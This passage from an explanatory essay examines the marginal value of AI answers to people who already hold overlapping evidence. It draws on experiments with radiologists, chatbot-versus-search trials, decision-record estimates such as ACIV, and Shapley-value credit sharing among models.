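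Most participants could do the arithmetic but didn't notice that they needed to. The median fell to 0.09 among participants told to think carefully about what the averages implied. It was zero in a simpler version of the task, and also among participants told to work back to the original estimates. Participants had no trouble undoing other distortions, such as estimates multiplied by 1.5. They had trouble with the repeated source in particular, which doesn't fit the idea that people take every number at face value.

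Participants also differed widely. A statistical model with two types of participant put about 17% of them close to full correction and the rest at about 0.8. *Correlation Neglect in Portfolio Choice* (Eyster and Weizsäcker, 2016) gave people pairs of investment problems with identical attainable returns but differently correlated assets. People should have ended up with the same returns in both problems of a pair, but they behaved very differently in the two.

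These participants knew exactly how their sources overlapped, whereas an AI user usually has to guess which parts of an answer come from material they have already seen. That probably makes it harder to correct for the overlap, although the user may also suspect it without being told.

### Radiologists with an AI

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, which first circulated in 2023, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Along with each X-ray, the radiologists saw the patient's clinical history, an AI's predictions, both or neither, depending on the experimental condition. The AI was an image classifier that used only the X-ray to estimate the probability of each medical condition. The researchers judged accuracy against the averaged opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

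The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and an ideal combination of a radiologist's report and the AI's prediction would have been even more accurate. With the AI's help, the gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%, but the radiologists' accuracy did not improve on average. Having the clinical history, which the AI didn't have, reduced their average error by 4%.

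The average is flat because gains and losses cancel out. Radiologists did better when the AI's predicted probability of a condition was very low, and worse when it was in the middle range.

Two mistakes together fit this pattern best. First, the radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of only 0.26, when a perfect user would have given it 1. They gave their own evidence a weight of 0.88. Underweighting the AI's evidence can't explain the losses, because someone who moves in the right direction but not far enough still ends up closer to the best estimate. Second, the radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they had seen in the X-ray themselves. Agarwal and colleagues compared this explanation with two models in which radiologists allow for the overlap, and the data clearly favoured the explanation in which they ignore it.

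Someone who ignores the overlap can adjust their estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have some condition, and the AI gives one patient a 30% chance. Taken alone, that is evidence for the condition. But a radiologist who has already noticed a suspicious shadow might have expected the AI to give 60%, and should then be less worried on seeing 30%. In the experiment, AI predictions between 20% and 60% raised the radiologists' probabilities on average, although using the same information correctly would have lowered them.

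As a result, most cases were best left to either the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction. Still, 48% of the radiologists did improve on average. Agarwal and colleagues report that a later analysis of their data found that experience and unaided accuracy don't reliably predict who benefits. A 2026 study found larger gains among people who were better at judging their own accuracy.

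### Distrust as a partial remedy

Giving the AI too little weight is normally a mistake, but it limits the damage from double-counting. In the worked case with λ at 0.8, suppose the recipient ignores the overlap but also treats the AI answer as a quarter as precise as it really is. The error is 0.494, slightly better than the 0.500 without the AI and close to the 0.493 of a perfect user. With no overlap, the same distrust cuts the gain from 0.100 to 0.050.

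Kong and colleagues prove a version of this for yes-or-no decisions. If a person ignores correlation entirely and scales the AI's evidence by a factor β, the AI can make them less accurate only when the overlap λ is above 1 − β/2. At full weight (β = 1), this is the familiar threshold of 1/2. The ChatBench workers had a β of about 0.29, so their threshold was about 0.86, far above any overlap measured there.

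This may be why those workers gained so much more than the radiologists. The workers' accuracy rose from 61% to 82% with an AI answer. The data rule out complete correlation neglect, but there was too little overlap to tell how much of it the workers allowed for. Distrust was probably the larger problem. Workers with GPT-4o were right 85% of the time, compared with 88% for GPT-4o alone.

Advice to trust the AI more is therefore likely to help someone who shares little evidence with it. The same advice could backfire for a specialist looking at the same scan as the AI, unless it comes with an explanation of what the AI has already taken into account.

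### What the model leaves out

With normally distributed cues and a squared-error penalty, an AI answer is never worth more to someone who has other evidence than to someone who has none. The model therefore cannot represent complements, such as the message and its key or the two flags for a rare disease. It also has no action thresholds, so a small gain in precision always has a small value. It assumes that the recipient understands every cue they hold, so a page they couldn't follow shouldn't count towards λ.

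The model has only one decision, so the recipient cannot learn from experience when the AI tends to repeat what they already know. Amin and colleagues leave repeated use to future work. The trading experiment suggests that people may not learn much from feedback alone, but it lasted only ten rounds, which is short compared with years of working with the same system.

Finally, the AI in the model reports only a summary, much as the radiologists' AI gave probabilities without reasons. A chatbot can explain its answer and cite its sources, so the recipient may recognize familiar evidence and discount it. Kong and colleagues found some indirect evidence that this matters. They simulated a rule that settled disagreements between the worker and the AI using only the worker's stated confidence and the AI's accuracy on each question. The rule did 2.6 percentage points better than the real workers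 with GPT-4o but 1.4 points worse with Llama, probably because the workers could read Llama's answers and spot some of the bad ones.

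## If the answer could be found elsewhere, is it worth nothing?

The overlap coefficient counts only evidence the recipient already has. Much of what an AI model tells people is information they don't have but could find on a web page. An answer that only repeats such a page can still be valuable, because it saves some people a search and informs others who would never have searched.

### Known, looked up and merely public

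Suppose a landlord's letter gives a tenant four weeks to move out, and the tenant wants to know whether that is enough notice. The tenant knows what the letter and the lease say. Without an AI, they would search online and read one or two results. The relevant statute and a housing charity's handbook are also free online, but this tenant would not open them.

Without the AI, the tenant would decide based only on what they know or would look up. This tenant doesn't know the statute and wouldn't look it up, so an accurate AI answer about it is worth as much to them as it would be if the statute were secret.

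People leave a lot of public information unread. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,499 UK adults just after the July 2024 general election. Over the previous four weeks, 54% had got political information from television, but only 29% from internet search.

Even people who do search often stop at the results page. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tracked the browsing of 1,065 Americans for up to two weeks. For some of them, a browser extension hid AI Overviews, the summaries Google often places above its search results. On searches that produced an overview, people who could see it clicked through to an outside website an average of 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 times for people who couldn't. But even with the overview hidden,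 54% of these searches ended without a click to an outside website. Some of those people had presumably read what they needed in the snippets under the links. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports lower rates from observational data, in which people clicked a result in 15% of visits to pages without an overview and 8% of visits to pages with one.

People often ignore the links in a chatbot's answer, too. *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*, in Science News Explores, describes an experiment in which roughly 800 people used a version of ChatGPT that linked to its sources. Only about a quarter of them clicked on any link.

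### The value of a repeated answer

Let S be what a search would find, and let c be the time, effort and money spent searching, measured in the same units as the payoffs. Suppose the AI answer repeats S exactly and takes no time, effort or money to get.

Without the AI, the recipient can decide on the basis of H alone, which is worth v(H), or search first, which is worth v(H) + v(S|H) − c. It makes sense to search if v(S|H) is greater than c, so the better of the two options is worth

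v(H) + max(0, v(S|H) − c).

With the AI answer, the recipient has v(H) + v(S|H). The answer is therefore worth

v(S|H) − max(0, v(S|H) − c) = min(c, v(S|H)),

which is the smaller of what the search costs and what it would have been worth.

In the running example, the 70% search result is worth 20 to someone with no other source. If searching takes effort they value at 5, they would search without the AI and gain 15 overall. The AI answer gives them the full 20, so it is worth 5 to them. They would make the same choice without it, so they gain only the saved effort.

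If searching costs 50, the person would guess instead of searching, and be right half the time. The AI answer raises that to 70%, so it is worth the full 20, all of which comes from better decisions.

Now suppose that 1,000 people face this choice, and that searching costs 5 for 900 of them and 50 for the other 100.

| | Searching costs 5 | Searching costs 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 900 | 100 |
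| What they do without the AI | Search | Guess |
| Right choices without the AI | 630 | 50 |
| Right choices with the AI | 630 | 70 |
| Value of the AI answer to each person | 5 | 20 |
| Total value | 4,500 | 2,000 |

The average value is 6.5 per person (6,500/1,000), and more than two thirds of it is saved effort. The answer can change the decisions of only the 100 people for whom searching elsewhere takes a lot of effort. About 50 of them decide differently, 35 for the better and 15 for the worse, for a net gain of 20 right choices.

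The average helps estimate what people would pay for the AI, but not how it would change what they do. An AI with the same average value of 6.5 could change nobody's decision, if it saved everyone 6.5 worth of searching, or it could change many more people's decisions than this one does. The difference also matters for misuse, because saving a capable attacker an afternoon is not the same as helping someone who would have given up.

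The formula assumes that people search whenever it is worth the cost. Without that assumption, an answer that repeats S is worth c to anyone who would have searched and v(S|H) to anyone who wouldn't have. Someone who doesn't realize that a search would help might skip it, and the answer is then worth 20 to them, even though searching would have cost only 5.

Asking an AI also takes some effort. If asking takes 2 units of effort and searching takes 5, the answer is worth 3 to a person who would otherwise search and 18 to one who would otherwise guess. If asking takes more effort than searching, the AI is worth nothing to anyone who would have searched.

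### What makes a search costly

An AI answer most obviously saves time, but for many everyday questions it doesn't save much. In the experiment by Agarwal and Sen, hiding the overviews made no measurable difference to how satisfied people were with Google, how easy they found it to get information, or how good they thought the information was. Over 95% either noticed no change or weren't sure whether there had been one. We would expect this if the overviews mostly save people a click or two, though the ratings don't measure whether anyone made a worse decision.

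A search is also harder for someone who doesn't know what to ask. A chatbot can help by accepting a vague question, but *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (Allu and Kagan, 2026) found that it can also make the problem worse. In the experiment, 362 people in New York and New Jersey searched the same catalogue of several thousand events for one they would like to attend, and had a chance of winning a ticket to it. One group used menus and a search box, another used a chatbot, and the third used menus and an AI-powered search box.

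The chatbot users took longer (3.6 minutes on average, against 2.8 with the menus) and were less satisfied with the event they chose. Without a menu, they had to guess what was available, and they asked for things that weren't in the catalogue about twice as often as the menu users. They also looked at an average of 1.1 of the three broad categories (music, sports, and arts and theatre), compared with 1.9 for the menu users. The harm fell mainly on the 35% of participants who had no particular event in mind. In that group, chatbot users valued their chosen event at about $16 less than menu users did. People who already knew what they wanted had no detectable loss.

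Someone who searches for an answer also has to judge which page is right. *Evaluating search engines and large language models for answering health questions* (Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada, 2025) tested four search engines and seven language models on 150 health questions. The search engines answered only 50% to 70% correctly, often because many of the results didn't address the question. The language models were right about 80% of the time, though this varied with the wording of the prompt.

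A search that can fail changes the calculation. Suppose it finds the right page with probability q and otherwise finds nothing useful, so that it is worth q × v(S|H) − c. An AI answer that always gives the content of the right page is then worth the smaller of v(S|H) and

c + (1 − q) × v(S|H).

If searching takes effort worth 5 and has an 80% chance of success, the answer's marginal value is 5 + 4 = 9. The 5 is saved effort, and the 4 comes from better decisions when the search would have failed. So the claim that only 100 people in 1,000 can decide differently is true only if the other 900 would always have found the page.

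People often need general information applied to their particular case. The tenant may find a page on notice periods but not know which rule applies to their type of lease. Help of this kind seems to be a large part of what people use AI for, even in politics. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) classifies what people wanted from conversations about subjects such as public services, taxes and courts. Information seeking, writing and document processing made up 89.5% of users' messages, and much of this was practical help with documents and institutions. An answer that applies a public rule to someone's own lease adds something to the page that states the rule. But if the tenant could have done the same work with enough effort, the formula still applies, with that effort included in c.

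Finally, asking can be embarrassing or risky. A patient may be reluctant to raise a sexual problem with a doctor, and an employee who asks the personnel department how to file a complaint reveals that they may be about to file one. Asking a chatbot probably feels safer, although the company that runs it may keep a record. Experiments that pay strangers to research a set topic can't measure this embarrassment or risk, because the assigned questions reveal nothing about the participants.

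### Chatbots against ordinary search

Some of the best evidence on how chatbots compare with search comes from a randomized trial by Luettgau and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute. The 1,147 participants rated how much they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. They then researched two of these topics, chosen at random, using either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model), and rated all the statements again.

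Doing research widened the gap between belief in true statements and belief in false ones by 0.26 on the scale the researchers used. The effects of using a chatbot and using a search engine differed by 0.02. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the two gains as almost exactly equal, which is a little too strong. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.09 to 0.13, so a chatbot could be anywhere from about a third less effective than search to about 50% more effective. The researchers had decided in advance to treat differences of up to 0.05 as negligible, and the interval extends well beyond that range in both directions.

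The chatbot users took 17.9 minutes for the two topics, compared with 19.8 for the search users. So a chatbot saved about two minutes for someone who would have searched anyway, and provided the whole gain of 0.26 to someone who wouldn't have looked into the topic.

A comparison between chatbot users and search users can't detect that second kind of value, because everyone in the search group has to search. If researchers ran such a trial on the 1,000 people in the table, both groups would be right 70% of the time, and the AI would seem to make no difference to decisions. The researchers would miss the 20 extra right choices that the AI produces when people are free not to search.

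Other trials have found similar results from chatbots and search. In *Search or Chat?* (Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues, 2026), 194 people researched a debated question, such as whether to ban bottled water, using either a search engine or a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many new arguments they could list afterwards or in how well they explained their own position. With so few participants, though, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

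It is less clear whether chatbots save effort. The chatbot users in that study spent longer on the task than the search users, as they did when looking for events. But *The Decision to Verify* (2026) summarizes several earlier experiments in which chatbots saved effort. In one, people did equally well on 24 tasks with Bing Chat and Bing Search, but with the chatbot they took less time, used fewer clicks and felt more successful. In another, people choosing the best of several options visited fewer websites with ChatGPT than with Google, and chose no worse.

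People often like chatbots better too. In *From Search to Dialogue* (2026), 120 people tried both ChatGPT and Google on learning tasks, and ChatGPT scored higher on user experience and satisfaction. This preference may depend on having a choice. Agarwal and Sen redirected a third group to Google's chatbot-style AI Mode every time they searched. Many dropped out or got around the redirection, and those who stayed rated their satisfaction at about 3 out of 5, compared with about 4 in the other groups.

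Only one of these experiments tested adding an AI to an existing tool in a way that comes close to v(A|H). In Allu and Kagan's study, people with both menus and AI valued their chosen event at $30.44 on average, compared with $27.93 for people with menus and ordinary text search. The difference could easily be due to chance, and about half of the people who had both menus and AI never typed anything into the AI search box. The result is consistent with no benefit or with a benefit of several dollars.

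### What people lose by not searching

So far we have counted only the drawbacks of searching, but people also learn things along the way that they weren't looking for. If the drawbacks amount to 5 and these extras are worth 7, someone who switches to an AI that gives the same answer saves 5 but loses 7, leaving them 2 worse off.

In *Learning by Chatting?* (Mittal, Blodgett and Liao, 2026), people spent at least ten minutes a day for eight days learning about nutrition with either ChatGPT or Google (with AI Overviews turned off), and kept a diary of how they did it. Google users reported casual browsing in 44% of their entries, compared with 9% for ChatGPT users. They reported checking what they had read against another source in 19% of entries, compared with 3% for ChatGPT users. ChatGPT users were more likely to start with a narrow question about their own needs.

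On a final test, the ChatGPT users scored 11.6 on average and the Google users 12.9. This is weak evidence that ChatGPT was worse for learning, because the difference was not statistically significant and only 14 of the 40 people assigned to ChatGPT and 21 of the 40 assigned to Google finished the study. The largest gap was on a question about reading a nutrition label, which 57% of the ChatGPT users and 95% of the Google users got right. Some ChatGPT users had complained in their diaries that they hadn't seen any real labels.

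Melumad and Yun, who also ran the experiment with links, tested the effect on learning with many more people. Their participants learned about a topic from either a chatbot or web search and then wrote advice about it. PsyPost's *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* reports that readers who didn't know which tool the writers had used found the chatbot users' advice less informative and less helpful, even when both groups of writers had seen identical facts. People can therefore learn less from an AI answer than from a web page, even if the answer contains everything on the page. This matters most for knowledge they will need again, and much less for the tenant, who has one letter to deal with.

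### What users fail to get out of the model

An AI can also fall short of search because its users don't get the answer it is capable of giving. In the British medical trial by Bean and colleagues, people who used a model identified a relevant condition far less often than the model did alone, and less often than people who used their usual sources. When Fernández-Pichel and colleagues tested models and search engines on 150 health questions without human users, the models did better.

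The two studies used different questions and different models, so the users may not account for all of the reversal. But the gap of about 60 percentage points between the models and their users in the British trial is far larger than the models' lead of 10 to 30 points over the search engines. If a model is right 80% of the time and a fifth of its correct answers fail to reach the user, the user gets the right answer only 64% of the time, and can end up worse off than with a search engine that is right 70% of the time.

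A stronger model doesn't necessarily fix this. Allu and Kagan randomly assigned their chatbot users to GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4, and found no significant difference in how much users valued their choice, how satisfied they were or how long they took. But the models only worded the replies, while the same retrieval system picked the events for all of them. A model that asked people what they enjoy before searching might have done better.

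## How can the marginal value be estimated from records of decisions?

Computing v(A|H) requires knowing H, but nobody can write down everything a radiologist or a house buyer knows. Their decisions are much easier to record, so Guo and colleagues use those as a proxy for H. They reason that any information people use must eventually show up in their decisions. If adding an AI's output to the record of a person's decisions improves predictions of the outcome, the output probably contains information the person didn't use.

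Let D be the recorded decisions, A the AI's output, and R the best expected payoff that an ideal decision-maker could get from the information in brackets. The agent-complementary information value, or ACIV, is

ACIV = R(D, A) − R(D).

This is v(A|H) with D in place of H.

### Twenty days of umbrellas

For each case, the method uses the decision someone made without the AI, the AI's output, and the actual outcome. It fits one predictor of the outcome using only the decisions, and another using both the decisions and the AI's output. For each case, it turns each predictor's probability into the action with the best expected payoff, then calculates what that action would have earned given the actual outcome. The ACIV is the average payoff from the second predictor's actions minus the average payoff from the first's.

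Here are invented records for 20 days of the umbrella example, with the same losses as before (100 for getting soaked, 50 for carrying an umbrella on a dry day) and the same one-in-three threshold:

| Person's decision | AI forecast | Days | Days with rain | Best action, knowing only the decision | Best action, knowing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took umbrella | Rain | 6 | 5 | Take | Take |
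| Took umbrella | Dry | 4 | 2 | Take | Take |
| Left umbrella | Rain | 4 | 2 | Leave | Take |
| Left umbrella | Dry | 6 | 0 | Leave | Leave |

With so few records, the predictors can be frequencies. It rained on 7 of the 10 days when the person took the umbrella, and on 2 of the 10 when they left it. Someone who knows only the decision should therefore copy it. Copying it means carrying the umbrella on three dry days and getting soaked on two wet ones, for a total loss of 350, or 17.5 per day.

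The forecast changes the best action only in the third row. It rained on half of the days in that row, so taking the umbrella reduces the loss on those days from 200 to 100. The total loss falls to 250, or 12.5 per day, and the ACIV is 5 per day.

Someone with no information would do best to carry the umbrella every day, losing 27.5 per day. Following the AI forecast alone would reduce that loss to 17.5. The forecast is therefore worth 10 per day by itself, and 5 per day when added to this person's own decisions.

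Twenty days are far too few for a real estimate. If one of the two wet days in the third row had been dry, the chance of rain there would have been 25%, the best action would have been to leave the umbrella at home, and the ACIV would have been zero. A flexible predictor can also fit noise, which would make a useless AI look valuable. Guo and colleagues therefore recommend fitting the predictors on some records and testing them on others.

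The estimate also depends on the choice of predictor. When Guo and colleagues estimated the information value in a set of chest X-rays on a payoff scale from 0 to 1, they got 0.076 with a neural network, 0.086 with linear regression and 0.108 with gradient boosting (a method that combines many small decision trees). The neural network was the most accurate, but gradient boosting was the best calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities were closest to the actual frequencies. They prove that good calibration limits how far the estimate can fall short because of badly chosen actions, so they treat calibration as a better guide than accuracy when choosing a predictor.

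### What people missed in deepfake videos

Guo and colleagues applied the method to data from *Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds* (2022). They used the part in which 5,524 people watched videos and gave a percentage chance that each was fake. The participants then saw a computer vision model's prediction and could revise their answer.

The analysis treats people's unaided first answers, the AI's predictions and people's AI-assisted revised answers as separate signals, and adds seven hand-labelled features, such as blurriness or a flickering face. It measures information value on a scale from 0%, the performance of an ideal decision-maker with none of these signals, to 100%, the performance of one with all of them. The AI's predictions carried about 65% of the available information value, the first answers about 15%, and the revised answers about 30%.

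These values are for each signal alone, but they set a lower bound on the ACIV. The human decisions and AI predictions together must be worth at least 65%, since an ideal decision-maker could ignore the human decisions and use only the predictions. The AI therefore adds at least 50 percentage points to the 15% in the human decisions. After people had seen the AI's predictions, the value in their decisions rose by only 15 points, less than a third of what the AI could have added.

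The percentages depend on which signals are on the list. If the list had included the account that posted each video, for example, the total might have been larger and every share smaller.

These estimates also measure something different from accuracy. In the original study, people and the model were about equally accurate, and people with access to the model's prediction were more accurate than either alone. The AI may do so much better in the reanalysis because an ideal decision-maker can correct a model whose percentages are consistently too high or too low.

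The same calculation can show which features people overlook. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024) analyzed the data earlier in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* and found that, of all the features, a flickering face had the most unused value for people and the least for the AI. Seeing the AI's prediction reduced the unused value for people only a little. They may have needed to be told what to look for.

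### Do people gain more from a model with a higher ACIV?

Guo and colleagues tested this with 421 Americans who guessed the sale prices of houses in Ames, Iowa. Each participant priced 12 houses, then priced them again with an AI's prediction. Participants saw six facts about each house, but two of them (the year of remodelling and the quality of the materials) were labelled only "Feature X" and "Feature Y", with rescaled values that participants couldn't interpret.

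One AI used all six facts, including two that participants couldn't interpret. The other used only the four they could. The researchers added noise to the first model's inputs to make the two about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. Their ACIVs were still very different. Compared with using the human guesses alone, an ideal user could reduce the average error by 4.6 percentage points with the six-fact model and by 2.0 with the four-fact model.

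This table shows how far participants' average error actually fell, in percentage points:

| Explanation shown with the prediction | Six-fact AI (higher ACIV) | Four-fact AI (lower ACIV) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.96 | 6.33 |
| How each fact affected the prediction | 5.88 | 6.22 |
| The same, with facts that added new information highlighted | 6.94 | 5.31 |
| All participants | 6.24 | 5.96 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that the model with the higher ACIV led to greater improvements, but the overall difference was small and not statistically significant (p = 0.555). Results were slightly worse with the six-fact model than with the four-fact model when participants saw no highlighting, and clearly better when they did. Only about half of that change came from better results with the six-fact model, and the rest came from worse results with the four-fact model. So the experiment is better evidence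 for a way of explaining predictions than for choosing models by their ACIV.

Results from older data are similarly mixed. Guo and colleagues calculated ACIVs for four tasks in which 1,088 people made judgments before and after seeing an AI's advice. The two tasks with the highest ACIVs, about art and sarcasm, also had the largest real gains. Of the other two, census questions had a higher ACIV than questions about cities but less than half the real gain. The reduction in squared error was between 12% and 37% of the ACIV. A model's ACIV probably predicts to some extent how much the model helps, but four tasks are too few to show how accurately it does so.

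A later study by some of the same researchers found a case where help with a large theoretical value didn't make people more accurate. In *ComplLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) asked 232 people to judge whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic. The correct answer was the majority verdict of all the annotators, and everyone saw the verdict of one demographic group of annotators. With no further help, people were right 49.8% of the time. Direct predictions from a model trained on the task had the highest theoretical value of any help on offer, but with them people were right 48.2% of the time. With a list of relevant cues that the group's verdict didn't reflect, they were right 60.9% of the time.

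The same paper also has an example of the reverse, in which a language model did better with cues that would be worth nothing to an ideal user, because they were drawn from reviews the model already had. The model predicted whether a conference would accept a submission. It was right 76.6% of the time when it had the submission and its reviews, and 78.9% when it also had a list of the cues.

### What the estimate leaves out

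An AI can help people by more than its ACIV. Nobody whose only information is the recorded decision and the AI's output can do better on average than R(D, A), but real people may start from a worse position than R(D), because R(D) assumes ideal use of their decisions. For example, if everyone guessed house prices 10% too low, an ideal user of the guesses would correct for this. An AI that only corrected this error would help real people but have no ACIV. This probably partly explains why participants' errors fell by about 6 points with either model, more than the ACIVs of 4.6 and 2.0.

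The bound can also fail if people have information that can't be inferred from their decisions. The reader who can't understand a page's symbols has to guess, so their choices don't depend on its contents. An AI's explanation of the symbols would help them a lot, but its ACIV is zero because the records contain no information about the page. The researcher would have to record the page as well to measure the explanation's value.

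The opposite error occurs when people ignore information they have. Suppose the umbrella AI only looks at a photograph of the sky, and on the four days in the third row, the person saw the same dark clouds but left the umbrella at home out of habit. The forecast's ACIV is still 5. That is reasonable for deciding whether to give this person the AI, since a warning might break the habit. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the AI told them something they couldn't have known.

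A crude record has a similar effect. Someone who takes an umbrella may be certain of rain or may think it only slightly more likely than not, and the record is the same in both cases. In a demonstration with chest X-rays, Guo and colleagues used software to reduce radiologists' written reports to labels such as positive, negative or uncertain. Each of five AI models seemed to add at least 20% of the total available value to these labels. Some of that value may come from detail that the radiologists wrote down but the software dropped. Recording people's probabilities as well as their choices would reduce this problem.

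The method also requires a record of how each case turned out. House sales and rainfall are easy to check. But a bank finds out whether an applicant would have repaid a loan only if it grants the loan, and many personal or political decisions can never be clearly judged right or wrong. Researchers can substitute expert or majority opinion, as in the toxicity study, but the estimate then measures how much the AI helps someone agree with that opinion.

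Finally, a decision made on the spot doesn't show what the person could have looked up, so any public fact they hadn't yet read counts as new when the AI supplies it.

### Recording decisions after a search

The remedy is to let people use their ordinary sources before recording their decisions. Suppose the person in the umbrella example checks a weather website each morning, and so also takes the umbrella on the four days in the third row. They now lose 12.5 per day without the AI. The AI forecast no longer changes the best action on any day, so its ACIV falls from 5 to zero. It is still 5 for someone who would never have checked the website, so the search should be one that people would have done anyway. Recording decisions before and after the search would show how much of the AI's value it can replace.

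In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) collected similar records. They asked 43 doctors to diagnose written cases using resources such as Google, PubMed and the medical reference UpToDate, but no AI. The doctors recorded their answers, saw an analysis by a customized GPT-4, and could then revise. Their average score rose from 75% to 82%. For the final diagnosis and next steps, scores rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

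The 7-point rise is the doctors' actual gain, whereas the ACIV compares the best decisions possible from their first answers alone with the best possible from those answers plus the AI's. A flaw in using this study to estimate the ACIV is that the doctors pasted their own answers into the AI along with the case. The AI was told to analyse the case independently first, but in a sample of these conversations, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI answered first, its list included all three diagnoses from a comparable doctor only 3% of the time. An AI that repeats the doctor's answer adds less to it, so the AI should produce its output without seeing the recorded decision.

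Prediction markets offer ready-made records, because traders can read the news before they bet. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) compares market prices with forecasts from an AI system that searches the news. On 1,610 questions, the average squared error was 0.111 for the market and 0.126 for the AI. Averaging the two, with about a third of the weight on the AI, reduced the error to 0.106, so the AI slightly improved on the market despite being less accurate. On a separate set of 76 questions, the AI did better than the market even without seeing the market price (0.085 against 0.097). Giving it the price reduced its error to 0.075, so each source seemed to add information to the other.

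Some of those traders may have used AI, so the baseline may already include some of what AI can offer. When an AI is tested on past decisions, it may also find the outcome while searching. The report on the forecaster estimates that about 1.65% of its search results revealed later information, though this seems to have had little effect on its scores.

Even good records of this kind measure only the value of an AI that people consult last. People who see its answer first may search differently. In the model by Chen and colleagues, early advice can draw a person's attention away from the distinctions with the highest stakes. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people checking facts put in less effort when the AI was confident. But consulting the AI early can help. Everett and colleagues gave another 27 doctors the AI from the start, and these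 doctors scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than the doctors who saw it second.

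## If several models give the same answer, does any one of them matter?

Suppose the running example now has two AI models, A and B, instead of one, and B always gives the same answer as A. The recipient still has the search result, which is right 70% of the time. Adding either model, or both, raises their right choices from 70 in 100 to 80.

If either A or B disappears, the recipient asks the other and loses nothing. If both disappear, they lose 10. A source's leave-one-out value is the loss from removing only that source, so it is zero for each model, although the pair is worth 10.

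Both zeros are correct, but they only measure the effect of removing one model while the other stays. Together, the models still influence the recipient, who overturns the search result in 38 cases out of 100 because of the answer they share. If the recipient is an attacker, the 10 is a harm, and each developer can truthfully say that withdrawing only its own model would prevent none of it.

Leave-one-out values can also add up to more than the sources are worth together. The two analysts who reported on the technology company were worth 48 together, but removing either one reduces that value by 40, so their leave-one-out values add up to 80.

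Researchers run into the same problem when they test which part of a document an AI answer depends on, commonly by hiding a passage and checking whether the answer changes. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) tried this on long documents that give the same fact more than once. In a sample of 81 inputs, between 40% and 55% of the correct answers survived when the researchers hid one copy of the fact, but not when they hid every copy. The true share may be higher, because some facts were still visible in a figure or logo. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which every agent in a team of AI agents has a clone. Removing any one agent then changes nothing, so every agent's leave-one-out value is zero, however much the team's result depends on the work they do.

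Real models sometimes disagree, even if they tend to share errors. Suppose B copies A in some fraction of cases and otherwise gives its own answer, which is right 80% of the time, independently of A and the search. The recipient should follow the models when they agree and use the search result to break ties when they don't.

| How often B copies A | Value of the pair | Leave-one-out value of each model |
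|---|---|---|
| Always | 10 | 0 |
| 90% of cases | 10.6 | 0.6 |
| Half of cases | 13.2 | 3.2 |
| Never | 16.4 | 6.4 |

In the last row, both models are right in 64 cases out of 100 and they disagree in 32. The search settles 70% of those disagreements correctly, for a total of 86.4 correct answers per 100. The second row is probably more useful for understanding a market of close imitators, where any single model can look almost worthless even if people rely heavily on the group.

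### Dividing the credit

Anyone who wants to pay the two developers for the 10, or blame them for it, needs a rule for dividing it. Leave-one-out gives nothing to either. Another rule credits each model with what it added when it appeared. The first model then gets 10 and the second gets nothing, even if they are identical and came out a day apart.

In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967), the Shapley value gives each player the average of what they add to those already there, over all the possible orders of arrival. A arrives first half the time and adds 10, and arrives second the other half and adds nothing, so its Shapley value is 5.

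| Rule | A's credit | B's credit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Order of arrival, A first | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Order of arrival, B first | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Shapley value | 5 | 5 | 10 |

For n sources, the Shapley value of source i is

φᵢ = (1/n) Σ_S [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|),

where the sum runs over every set S of the other sources, including the empty set, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets that are the same size as S. With two models there are only two sets to consider. A adds 10 to the empty set and 0 to the set containing B, and half of 10 + 0 is 5.

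Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, used this formula to value training data. The players are the data points, and the value of a set is the performance of a model trained on it. They wanted a rule that meets three conditions: a point that never changes performance gets nothing, two points that always contribute equally get the same value, and a point's value for two tasks together is the sum of its values for each. Only the Shapley formula meets all three, up to a constant multiplier. Requiring the points' values to add up to the total gain sets that constant to 1/n.

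An exact calculation would require training a model on every subset of the data, which is over a million subsets for just 20 points. Ghorbani and Zou instead put the points in a random order, add them one at a time, record each gain, and repeat with new orders. They stop each pass once further points make almost no difference.

In one test, Ghorbani and Zou used Data Shapley values to look for mislabelled examples, inspecting the lowest-valued points first. This found the errors with fewer inspections than leave-one-out, which did about as well as random inspection on two of the three models. In another, they valued the data that 22 British health centres had contributed to predictions of colon cancer, and the data from one centre, in Nottingham, had a clearly negative value. They suspect that this is because age was the strongest predictor in the data as a whole but didn't distinguish patients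 from healthy people in Nottingham. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) reports that the method has since become popular, particularly in healthcare.

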